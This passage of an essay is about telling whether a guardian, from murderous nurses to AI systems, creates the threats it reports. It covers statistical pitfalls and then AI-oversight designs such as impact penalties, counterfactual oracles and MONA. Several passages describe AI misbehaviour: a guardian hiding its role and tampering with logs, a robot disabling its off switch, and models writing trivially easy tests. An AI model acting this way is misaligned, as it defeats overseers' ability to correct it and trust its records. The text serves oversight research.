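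Murders by a nurse can be hard to detect in a ward's total deaths because the total varies so much from year to year. Suppose a ward normally has 100 deaths a year, and a nurse who works a quarter of the hours kills eight more patients. The total rises to 108, but chance alone would produce at least that many deaths in more than one year in five. On the nurse's own shifts, deaths rise from 25 to 33, and chance alone would produce at least that many in only about 7% of years. Comparing the nurse with his colleagues therefore gives stronger evidence than the ward's total, though still not conclusive evidence.

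Someone at Oldenburg seems to have made such a comparison. Klinikum Oldenburg (2016) announced that it had given investigators an incomplete list of deaths, and probably resuscitations, from Högel's time there. The list showed that he was present unusually often. This weakens Tenzer's claim that the hospital's figures showed no warning signs, which the hospital had an obvious interest in making.

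### One in 342 million

Lucia de Berk was a children's nurse in the Netherlands. After a child in her care died suddenly, hospital officials picked out eight more deaths or resuscitations on her shifts as suspicious, and investigators added cases from two other hospitals where she had worked. At her trial, a criminologist put the probability of so many deaths on her shifts by chance at 1 in 342 million. She received a life sentence, and in 2004 an appeal court found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders. A new trial cleared her in 2010.

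In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a 2022 report for the Royal Statistical Society, Green, Gill and colleagues say that the true probability in her case may have been as high as 1 in 25.

The criminologist had calculated a probability for each of the three hospitals and multiplied them together. With this method, an ordinary nurse would look guilty if she changed jobs often enough. Suppose she had a 50% chance at each hospital of seeing at least as many deaths as she did. After 20 hospitals, the product would be about 1 in a million, even though nothing unusual had happened at any of them.

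The calculation also left out innocent reasons for a nurse to see more deaths. In one hospital that Green and colleagues describe, most deaths happened in the morning, when the most nurses were on duty, so for most full-time nurses, more deaths happened during their shifts than outside them. De Berk had also earned promotion to harder tasks. Around the same time, managers moved babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to wards like hers.

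She was probably more conscientious than many of her colleagues too. A nurse who checks on patients often will find a death sooner, so it goes into the record on her shift rather than the next. Her vigilance could have increased the deaths on her own record without increasing the ward's total.

The judges asked de Berk whether she could explain the deaths, and she could not. An honest guardian may not know why its record looks bad, so its failure to explain it is weak evidence against the guardian.

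### Ten guilty crews in 10,000

If guilt is rare, most of the people flagged by even a fair comparison can be innocent. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 fire crews cause incidents, and that all 10 have three times the usual number. Suppose also that bad luck, dry land or careful record-keeping triples the count for 1% of the honest crews, or about 100. An overseer who flags every crew with a tripled count will flag about 110 crews, and only 10 of them, about 9%, will be guilty.

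Although an honest crew has only a 1% chance of a tripled count, a crew with a tripled count has a 91% chance of being honest. The prosecutor's fallacy is to mistake the first probability for the second. Even if the figure of 1 in 342 million had been correct, it would have been the chance of so many deaths if only luck was involved, not the chance that de Berk was innocent. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that a given medical worker is a serial killer at around one in millions, so a very unlikely coincidence can still be the best explanation.

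A 9% chance of guilt is far too low to justify punishing a crew, but it is about 90 times the chance for a crew picked at random, so it is a good reason to investigate. Suppose the overseer puts trackers on the flagged crews' engines, and the results look incriminating for 90% of guilty crews and 1% of honest ones. Nine guilty crews and one honest crew would then remain under suspicion.

The second check helps this much only if the first one doesn't influence it. In de Berk's case, investigators already suspected her when they read her diary, and gave a sinister meaning to remarks about "a very great secret" and a "compulsion". Better evidence settled the case of Harold Shipman, an English doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. Other doctors had noticed how many of his patients died, but the police found too little evidence to charge him until they learned of altered wills that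 left him money.

A big enough difference can rule out luck without ruling out other causes. In the 1980s, 57 cardiac arrests occurred while the American nurse Jane Bolding was the primary nurse on duty, and no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist put the probability of this happening by chance at about 1 in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the figures placed her at the scene but did not connect her with any crime. People suspected a nurse after a cluster of baby deaths at a Toronto hospital, but latex in new feeding tubes and bottles may have been responsible.

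### Judging deaths without knowing who was on duty

Investigators can create a damning comparison by deciding which deaths count as suspicious. Suppose a nurse is on duty for half of a ward's hours, and 20 unclear deaths occur on her shifts and 20 on other shifts. If reviewers call an unclear death suspicious 60% of the time when they know she was there and 40% of the time otherwise, they will count 12 suspicious deaths on her shifts and eight on the others. Her apparent rate is 50% higher than her colleagues', only because people already suspected her.

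Green and colleagues therefore recommend that pathologists judge each death before they learn whether the suspect had access to the patient. Some American pathologists object that the circumstances of a death could always be relevant to its cause. Green and colleagues reply that a court will consider the suspicion anyway, so it will count the suspicion twice if the pathologist has already included it.

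The expert review at Oldenburg, von Knobelsdorff's *Gutachten* (2014), did not follow this advice. It examined the files of patients who had died in intensive care, matched against Högel's duty roster. It included no files from other shifts, so it could not show how many deaths would have looked suspicious when Högel was off duty. Von Knobelsdorff's conclusion that someone had interfered may well be right, but a blind comparison would have made it stronger.

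The report for the Royal Statistical Society also recommends that a panel independent of both the suspect and the employer list every plausible cause. A hospital might prefer to blame one bad nurse rather than its own staffing cuts. Experts should also state how large a difference is, not only how unlikely it would be by chance. Lawyers may struggle to put such advice before a jury. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) discusses the English nurse Ben Geen, who also received a life sentence. The judge refused to let two experts explain to the jury how the investigation might be biased, on the grounds that their points were common sense.

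### Did the threats come before or after?

If a guardian causes threats, more threats should follow its interventions than precede them. The simplest test is to compare the number of threats in the week before each intervention with the number in the week after, but this can suggest that the guardian causes threats when it doesn't, or miss the effect when it does.

Suppose a town averages one attack a week, and its guardian sends patrols after any week with three. If the patrols do nothing, the next week will have about one attack. If they provoke one more, it will have about two. Attacks will still fall from three to two, so a guardian that provokes attacks will seem to prevent them. But a guardian that forecasts well may send patrols just before attacks that were coming anyway, and will seem to cause them. The overseer should instead compare patrolled weeks with weeks that looked equally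 dangerous beforehand but had no patrols.

The recorded time of an event may also be wrong. Green and colleagues note that in some hospitals, a death at night gets an official time only when a doctor arrives in the morning. Memory is no more reliable. Many of Högel's colleagues at Oldenburg recalled that resuscitations became less frequent after he left, but Tenzer says the hospital's figures showed no such fall.

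Timing can also help to clear a suspect. When deaths rose on a ward for newborn babies in England, people suspected foul play until a statistician worked out when the rise began. A specialist in newborn care recognised the date as the one when the ward's milk formula supplier changed. The matching dates gave investigators a possible explanation they had missed, though they don't prove that the milk killed anyone.

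### Attacks that trigger attacks

Researchers can study timing more systematically with self-exciting models, also called Hawkes processes, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Some events occur at a background rate, and earlier events trigger the rest. PredPol's earthquake formula is one such model. According to *Flexible multivariate spatio-temporal Hawkes process models of terrorism* (2022), researchers have also used them to study bombings in Northern Ireland and terrorism in three south-east Asian countries.

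The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. In PredPol's formula it is θ. Suppose the background rate is four attacks a month and n is 0.6. Those four attacks trigger 2.4 more on average, which trigger 1.44 more, and so on. The total is 4/(1 − 0.6), or 10 attacks a month, of which earlier attacks triggered six. *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) explains that the branching ratio is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered. As with the loop gain, the number of attacks can grow without limit if n is above 1.

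The branching ratio, unlike the loop gain, can include revenge and copycat attacks that have nothing to do with the guardian. An overseer can separate these from the threats the guardian triggers by treating threats and interventions as two types of event. If each threat leads to 0.5 interventions on average, and each intervention directly triggers 0.8 threats, one threat leads to 0.4 more threats through the guardian.

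*Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process* (2025) describes a model of attacks between January 2018 and June 2021. Its two types of event are attacks in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province in north-west Pakistan, and attacks in the Kabul–Nangarhar region of Afghanistan. The estimates suggest that attacks on one side of the border triggered attacks on the other. The observed number of attacks over time stayed within the range that covered 95% of the model's simulated histories.

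In such a model, "triggered" means only that attacks tend to follow each other in a particular pattern. A commander who planned attacks in both countries a week apart would produce the same pattern, even if the second attack would have gone ahead without the first. The researchers suggest that attacks that cluster within a region may have been coordinated in advance.

A changing background rate can also look like triggering. If militants attack more in summer because mountain passes are open, fitting a model with a constant background rate will make it look as if those attacks trigger each other. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) notes that without any triggering, a Hawkes process reduces to a background rate that varies with time and place. In the Pakistan study, the background rate could change direction on three dates, which reduces this problem but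 doesn't show why the rate changed. The result therefore depends partly on how much the researchers let the background rate vary.

*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) reports that the strength of triggering differs between regions and that the branching ratio may also change over time. Last year's estimate may therefore be wrong for a guardian whose rules have since changed. Many records are also too coarse to show the order of events. *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events* (2024) uses daily counts of violence, which can't show whether a patrol arrived before or after a fight on the same day.

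### Who started it?

An overseer can also trace a single threat back to its origin. The main questions are who proposed the harmful act, who supplied the means, and whether the threat would have existed without the guardian's help. The overseer can often answer them from physical evidence or messages, without needing thousands of similar cases.

In Högel's case, the evidence pointed to the guardian as the cause. In July 2005 the senior doctor at Delmenhorst told the police that Högel had injected a patient with Gilurytmal, a heart drug, without authorization. Police found ampoules of various drugs in his locker. Investigators later exhumed more than 130 bodies and found traces of heart drugs in some. But such evidence can be lost, and families had already cremated 101 of the patients who died at Delmenhorst while he worked there.

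Physical evidence also needs a comparison and a margin of error. Green and colleagues describe a nurse who received a life sentence partly because a dead patient had more potassium in her eye fluid than a pathologist expected. The pathologist had based this expectation on an unrepresentative sample and hadn't stated how uncertain it was. A better analysis showed the reading was within the margin of error, and a second court acquitted the nurse.

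Evidence that a guardian helped create a threat doesn't always prove that the threat would not have arisen otherwise. The indicators of entrapment have the same limitation, since an informant may supply a bomb to someone who would soon have bought one elsewhere. Tenzer said the 12 Oldenburg patients were all so ill that they could have died without interference. Högel may have induced their cardiac arrests even if a few would have died within days.

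Tracing is weakest when the guardian provokes a threat without taking part in it. If state A's tanks frighten state B into buying its own, B proposes the purchase, pays for the tanks and trains the crews. An investigator who follows the orders and the money will find nothing that leads back to A.

### Records in someone else's hands

A record is much better evidence if the guardian neither collects nor edits it. Shipman altered his patients' medical records to make healthy people look as if they had been ill, and anyone who relied on those records would have thought the deaths were natural. At Santa Croce Camerina, the emergency call logs were useful because the firefighters did not keep them.

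The pharmacy at Oldenburg had a record of this kind. It supplied drugs to the hospital at Delmenhorst, where Högel was using Gilurytmal, and sent the hospital monthly figures. In spring 2004 it pointed out that use of the drug was rising. A committee of senior staff at Delmenhorst discussed this on 13 April and made Gilurytmal a standard drug because there had been so many special orders. This made the drug easier to order.

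The committee took the rise as a sign of demand and gave the ward more latitude when it should have asked why so many patients needed the drug. Högel worked there for another year. The Lower Saxony parliament's report *Konsequenzen aus den Krankenhausmorden ziehen* (2016) says that stock and delivery records helped the police work out how much of the drug the hospital had used in early 2005. An independent record is therefore little help until someone examines it with the right question in mind. This account of the committee's decision comes from Tenzer, whose hospital runs the pharmacy and had reason to blame Delmenhorst.

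Independent records, like the hospital injury records in the patrol trial, are best for exposing fabricated threats and detection effects. Even if they confirm that a danger has grown, they can't show who caused the increase. They may also become less independent, for example if a hospital starts using the guardian's alerts to decide which injuries count as violent.

### An AI guardian with complete logs

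If an AI guardian's logs recorded everything it saw, predicted, said and did, an overseer would know far more about it than anyone knew about Högel. Each kind of evidence would still have weaknesses.

A developer might run thousands of copies of a model, which would make it easy to start comparing each copy with its peers. But the copies would probably share the same bad habits. If all of them provoked threats, none would stand out, just as Högel would not have stood out in a hospital where every nurse acted as he did. The overseer would need to compare them with a different model or with human guardians in similar places.

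Complete logs could greatly reduce confounding. A nurse may act on a feeling she never writes down, but if the guardian decides using only logged information, the overseer knows every factor that could have influenced its choice. The overseer could then look for cases where the guardian had the same information but acted differently. A consistent guardian would produce few such cases, but software updates might create more. Suppose the old version sent patrols when the forecast risk of attack was above 10%, and the new version does so only above 12%. Places with a forecast of 11% got patrols before the update and none afterwards. If nothing else changed, a fall in attacks there would suggest that the patrols had caused some of them.

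Logs would also put the guardian's actions in exact order, but they would show only when the guardian learned of a plan, not when the planning began. If the guardian first contacted a group on Monday and learned on Tuesday that the group was planning an attack, the overseer could not rule out that the planning had begun on Sunday, before the contact.

The overseer could trace a threat's origin by searching for the first message that mentioned an attack and for any money, code or weapons that the guardian supplied. A guardian that wanted to conceal its role could avoid leaving such evidence. It could provoke a rival with a series of messages that each looked harmless, or withhold a reassurance that would have calmed the rival. It could also tamper with the logs, as agents in the Hugging Face incident did with some of their transcripts.

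Even an accurate log might be too big to understand. If a guardian took a million actions a day and each reviewer checked one a minute for eight hours a day, keeping up would take more than 2,000 reviewers. Another AI system could read much faster, but it might miss the same things as the guardian, especially if the two had similar training. A large group of agents might also carry out a harmful act without any agent proposing it in a single message. One agent could ask a question, another could suggest a tool, and a third could use it on a real target.

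A log of the guardian can show that a patrol went out and that a riot followed two days later, but not what the rioters would have done if the patrol had stayed at base. The overseer would still need outside records, such as hospital admissions or interviews with the rioters, and would have to make sure that the guardian could not edit the records or choose who was interviewed.

### What each explanation predicts

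An overseer who finds one suspicious pattern should check whether the other patterns point to the same explanation, because induced threats, fabricated threats and detection effects can all give a guardian a higher threat count than its peers. The table shows what to expect if only one explanation applies and nothing else changes.

| Evidence | Pre-existing threat | Induced threat | Fabricated threat | Detection effect |
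|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with peers in similar places | Similar count | Higher count | Higher count | Higher count, but similar if peers search equally hard |
| Timing | Threats begin before the guardian acts | Threats rise after the guardian acts, sometimes years later | Reports rise without matching events | Reports rise with searching, but many of the threats began earlier |
| Origin | Other people propose the act and supply the means | The trail leads to the guardian's help, or to a reaction against it | The trail ends at the guardian's own report | The threat began elsewhere, and the guardian only found it |
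| Independent records | Confirm the threat, with no rise after the guardian acts | Confirm the threat and show a rise | Show no sign of the threat | Confirm the threat but show no rise |

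## Which rules would stop a guardian from gaining by threats it causes?

An overseer who catches a guardian causing threats can replace it, but the next guardian will have the same incentives unless the rules change. Rules can stop a guardian from gaining more latitude by reporting danger, or limit how much danger its interventions create. The developers of an AI guardian can also change the goals it learns.

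### Latitude that doesn't depend on the guardian's reports

The bluntest rule fixes the guardian's latitude in advance. In the simple model of the loop, a guardian that added a net 0.5 units of threat for each unit of latitude raised the threat from 10 units to 20. If the overseer fixes its latitude at 10 units, the threat settles at 15. The guardian still does harm, but it gains nothing by reporting or creating more danger, and the loop can't make the threat grow without limit.

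A fixed limit can be far too low in a real emergency. The useful guardian in the same model removed a net 0.2 units of threat for each unit of latitude. If the pre-existing threat jumped from 10 to 100, latitude that grew with the danger would let this guardian bring the level down to about 83. With latitude fixed at 10 units, the guardian could only bring the level down to 98. An overseer could keep a reserve for emergencies, but somebody would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

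A separate body could make that decision. It would have to estimate only the pre-existing threat, because an accurate estimate of the total would include the threats the guardian induced. In the town where patrols raised the monthly chance of an attack from 10% to 25%, an assessor who reported 25% would be accurate but would help justify the patrols that caused the increase.

Assessors usually know less than the guardian and often get their information from it. Inspectors who hope to work for the guardian one day have a reason to judge it generously, and an agency that assesses threats may get a bigger budget when there are more threats to assess. Flat pay helps with the budget problem, as it would have for the volunteers paid by the hour, but it also gives a fire crew less reason to hurry to a real fire.

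Powers can also expire on a set date unless the overseer renews them. The guardian then has to make its case again, and its critics don't need a majority to repeal the powers. But the guardian gains most from danger just before the renewal vote, so the overseer should be wary of a sudden rise in danger at that time.

The United States has used both an expiry date and an outside review to check a surveillance power. After the attacks of September 2001, section 215 of the Patriot Act gave investigators wider access to business records until a set date. From 2006 the National Security Agency used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. When a leak exposed the programme in 2013, officials said the agency's surveillance programmes had helped stop more than 50 plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, reported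 in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone programme made a concrete difference to an investigation. The power lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law that ended bulk collection.

Expiry dates had achieved little before the leak, because Congress had renewed the power several times. The case is good evidence that an outsider can correct a guardian's exaggerated claims, but not that an outsider can detect threats the guardian causes. The board was judging whether the programme worked, not whether it created threats.

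### Measures that provoke less

An overseer can also restrict how the guardian intervenes, for example by preferring defences that can't be used to attack and by requiring evidence against a suspect before anyone invites him to join a plot. An AI system that guards a computer network could be free to repair its own weaknesses but need outside approval to break into a suspected attacker's machines, whose owner might retaliate or turn out to be innocent. It could also be barred from offering a hacker tools unless it had evidence against him from before their first contact. These restrictions can do harm, because repairs may come too late when an attacker is already inside a hospital's computers.

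### Making an AI guardian pay for disruption

Developers can build the cost of disruption into an AI system's training. An impact penalty takes points away when the world ends up different from a baseline, which is an estimate of how things would otherwise be:

reward = points for the task − β × distance from the baseline

Here β sets how much disruption matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measured distance by how much harder it had become to reach other situations. If an action makes three of ten possible situations impossible to reach, the distance is 0.3. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gave the system a set of extra goals and measured how much each action changed its ability to achieve them. In the paper's small simulated worlds, five randomly chosen goals were enough.

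Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that disables its own off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and so does a guardian that provokes a threat and receives more latitude. The penalty could directly discourage guardians from provoking threats in this way, if it counts latitude gained later.

The baseline determines whether a guardian is penalized for the threats it provokes. Suppose a town is peaceful when its guardian arrives, and the guardian patrols for one week in January. In February a gang moves in for unrelated reasons, and in March it carries out four attacks. Anger at the patrols leads to six more attacks that month. For simplicity, the distance from the baseline is the number of extra attacks.

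| Baseline | What the overseer compares | Attacks the guardian pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The town in March with the town when the guardian arrived | 10 |
| Inaction | The town in March with the same town if the guardian had never acted | 6 |
| Stepwise inaction | The town after each action with the town if the guardian had skipped only that action | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction with projections | Forecasts of both towns for the following months | 6, if the forecasts are right |

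The starting state is a poor baseline because it penalizes the guardian for the gang's attacks too, and gives it a reason to prevent harmless changes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot crossed a restaurant where a conveyor belt was carrying sushi towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, two of the three distance measures led the robot to take the sushi off the belt, because the restaurant could never return to its starting state once the customer ate the sushi.

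The inaction baseline matches the definition of an induced threat, but it can reward a guardian for undoing its own rescue. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a vase that would break at the end of a conveyor belt. The robot earned 50 points for taking the vase off. Because the vase would have broken without the robot, the robot then lost points for as long as the vase stayed whole. Under most versions of the penalty, it collected its 50 points and put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, if a guardian earned 10 points for saving a mayor from an assassin and lost one for every month she stayed alive, it would lose more points by protecting her for a year than it had earned by rescuing her, so it would score higher if it let the next assassin through.

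Stepwise inaction solves this problem because it penalizes the guardian for each change only once. In the vase test, none of the penalties with this baseline led the robot to put the vase back. But without projections, the guardian receives no penalty for the six attacks in March, since by then they would happen whatever it did next. If it were also rewarded for stopping attacks, it could gain by provoking them without penalty and then stopping them.

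Even a short delay can make the penalty for an action far too small. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that will be switched off unless it disables its off switch within two steps. At the discount rate in their experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch should be 250 points, compared with being switched off. Under the simple stepwise rule it is one point, because a robot that does nothing on the first step can still disable the switch on the second. In their tests, a robot trained with the simple rule did disable its switch. Projections can correct this, but a guardian using them has to predict how angry people will be months later.

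Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. A robot driver would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, once a guardian has helped to create a crisis, almost anything it does may look harmless compared with doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always hands its decisions to a human. A guardian would then be penalized for a threat only if a human in its place would not have provoked it.

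*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that did each other favours, some of which could harm an absent team. The penalty reduced the rate of harm among these risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. A guardian with such a penalty might similarly provoke fewer people partly because it would protect fewer people.

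In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) added separate overseers that score an agent's proposed actions but can't act themselves. The agent receives a penalty when the overseers score an action very differently from a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The weight of the penalty rises after each violation and falls after each safe action. With a target of one violation in 20 actions, it takes 19 safe actions to offset the increase from one violation. Causing harm therefore reduces the agent's freedom to act, which reverses the usual loop in which a guardian gains from threats it causes. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had deliberately misaligned, and violation rates stayed close to the target.

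### Forecasts that count only when nobody reads them

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to stop an AI system from gaining by its influence on events. The design is for an oracle, which is an AI system that only answers questions. This "counterfactual oracle" makes a forecast, and a random draw occasionally hides that forecast from everyone. When the forecast is hidden, an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the forecast.

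The oracle can earn points only when nobody reads its forecast, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen in that case. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, because what happens there doesn't affect its reward. In the town where a forecast of p led to a 0.1 + 0.6p chance of attack, the oracle would forecast 0.10, which is the pre-existing threat that a separate assessor needs to know.

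The forecast may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small neural network on imaginary companies whose profits depended partly on its predictions. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that were kept hidden, but not on those that were published. For example, it predicted a profit of 6 for a company that would have made 6 if the forecast had stayed hidden, but the company made 7.8 after the forecast was published. Retraining on published results would have led the network to predict 10.5 for the same company, and that forecast would have come true.

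Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world", because anyone who asks for a forecast intends to read it. The objection is weaker for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acts on them. A forecast of the danger if nobody acts serves that purpose. But an overseer considering patrols also needs to know that patrols would raise the risk from 10% to 16%, and the oracle has no incentive to work that out.

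The design is also slow and demanding. If the draw hid 1% of monthly forecasts, one town would supply a scored forecast about every eight years, and people would have to leave that month's warning unread. They couldn't ask a second oracle, because the first might predict their reaction to the second one's answer. An automatic system must also be able to check the answer to the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the draw hides forecasts only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. People then don't have to ignore real warnings, but the oracle depends on how well it imagines the world.

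*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that if several forecasts would each come true once announced, even a purely predictive AI could effectively choose between them. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a range fixed by a mathematical rule. In simple cases, the range runs from the forecast that would be correct if the oracle gave no information to the forecast that repeated forecasting would settle on. For the town, that is 10% to 25%, and the overseer could see from the width of the range that the response could create danger. But the method assumes the oracle can already predict how people would react to every possible answer.

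*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a forecaster on a fixed dataset and never rewarding it for what happens after anyone uses its forecasts. The forecaster could then check the actions other AI systems propose and block any that would raise the risk of harm too far above the risk from not acting. For example, if a guardian's patrols would raise the chance of an attack from 10% to 16%, the odds of an attack would rise by 71%, and a strict enough limit would block the patrols.

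In this design, the assessor is separate from the guardian and has no stake in the result. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the design as complementary to checks on the whole system. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous forecaster by accident, but their proof depends on assumptions about training and does not cover honest mistakes or human misuse. They also have not shown that the guarantee holds when several such forecasters interact, so it does not yet rule out collusion between assessors.

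### Removing the reward for provocation

Even if danger brings a guardian more latitude, its developers can train it to ignore that benefit when it caused the danger. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method in which designers label part of the world "delicate", meaning the system should not use it as a means to an end. They estimate how that part would have developed if the system had taken some default action, then score every possible action as if the delicate part had developed that way.

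In one example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point for taking the long path and 10 for the short one, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is delicate, the robot scores each plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot will take the short path.

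For a guardian, the delicate part could be other people's hostility. If the guardian's provocation raised the risk from 5% to 20%, training with a path-specific objective would score the provocation as if the risk had stayed at 5%, so the guardian would gain nothing from it under the earlier permission rule. The guardian could still use the extra latitude if the risk rose for another reason.

This removes the motive but not the side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tried it on Krueger's simulated news site, treating readers' interests as the delicate part. Interests changed less than under ordinary population-based training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still changed, because even random recommendations affected readers. A guardian trained this way would also have no reason to calm people down, since it would get no credit for making them less hostile.

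The scoring is also difficult in practice. When effects unfold over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure how much of the reward came through the delicate part, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also removed the reward for long-term schemes, by training an AI system only on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action would be later. The overseer must not base that judgement on what actually happens. A guardian trained this way would earn nothing for stopping an attack it had provoked a month earlier, unless the overseer had approved of the provocation at the time.

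In one experiment, language models wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught them to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. Models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests but wrote much better programs. MONA doesn't prevent harmful actions that take only one step and look good to the overseer, and the team found that multi-step cheating could return if approval depended on outcomes. A guardian trained this way would therefore need an overseer who could foresee the anger its patrols would cause, because approval couldn't safely depend on the attacks that followed.

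### Can an aggressor veto protection?

If a guardian is penalized for every threat it provokes, its enemies can threaten to retaliate and so stop it from protecting anyone. Suppose police plan to guard a polling station where a gang would otherwise attack five voters. The gang announces that it will burn eight shops if the police turn up. Those fires would be induced threats, so an inaction baseline would penalize the police for all eight. The police would stay away, and the gang could attack the voters.

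Weighing the attacks a guardian prevents against those it provokes doesn't solve this. If five prevented attacks outweighed four fires, the gang could threaten six fires, and it wouldn't have to carry out a threat that worked. Rules that reduce a guardian's latitude after any harm have a similar flaw. If Overman and Bayati's method counted every attack as a violation, attackers could weaken a guardian by attacking more. Their guarantee also assumes that enough caution will eventually keep harm low, which isn't true if the cautious choice is to let an attack continue.

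The overseer could instead exempt the guardian from paying for retaliation by people it is lawfully stopping. A gang that knew this would have less reason to make threats, though it might still burn some shops. But a guardian could abuse the exemption by calling everyone it angered an aggressor. For example, State A would say B's new tanks proved B had always been hostile.

The exemption should therefore depend on independently checked evidence from before the intervention, much as *Jacobson* requires for predisposition. The police shouldn't be held responsible for the fires if the gang had attacked voters before and the police used no more force than they needed, but they should be if officers beat up bystanders and the bystanders' relatives rioted. The test will sometimes fail, because a new aggressor has no record of violence and a frightened neighbour may have one.

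The overseer should count the burned shops even when the guardian doesn't bear the loss, because the shopkeepers do. If guarding polling stations regularly led to fires that outnumbered the attacks it prevented, postal voting might protect people better.
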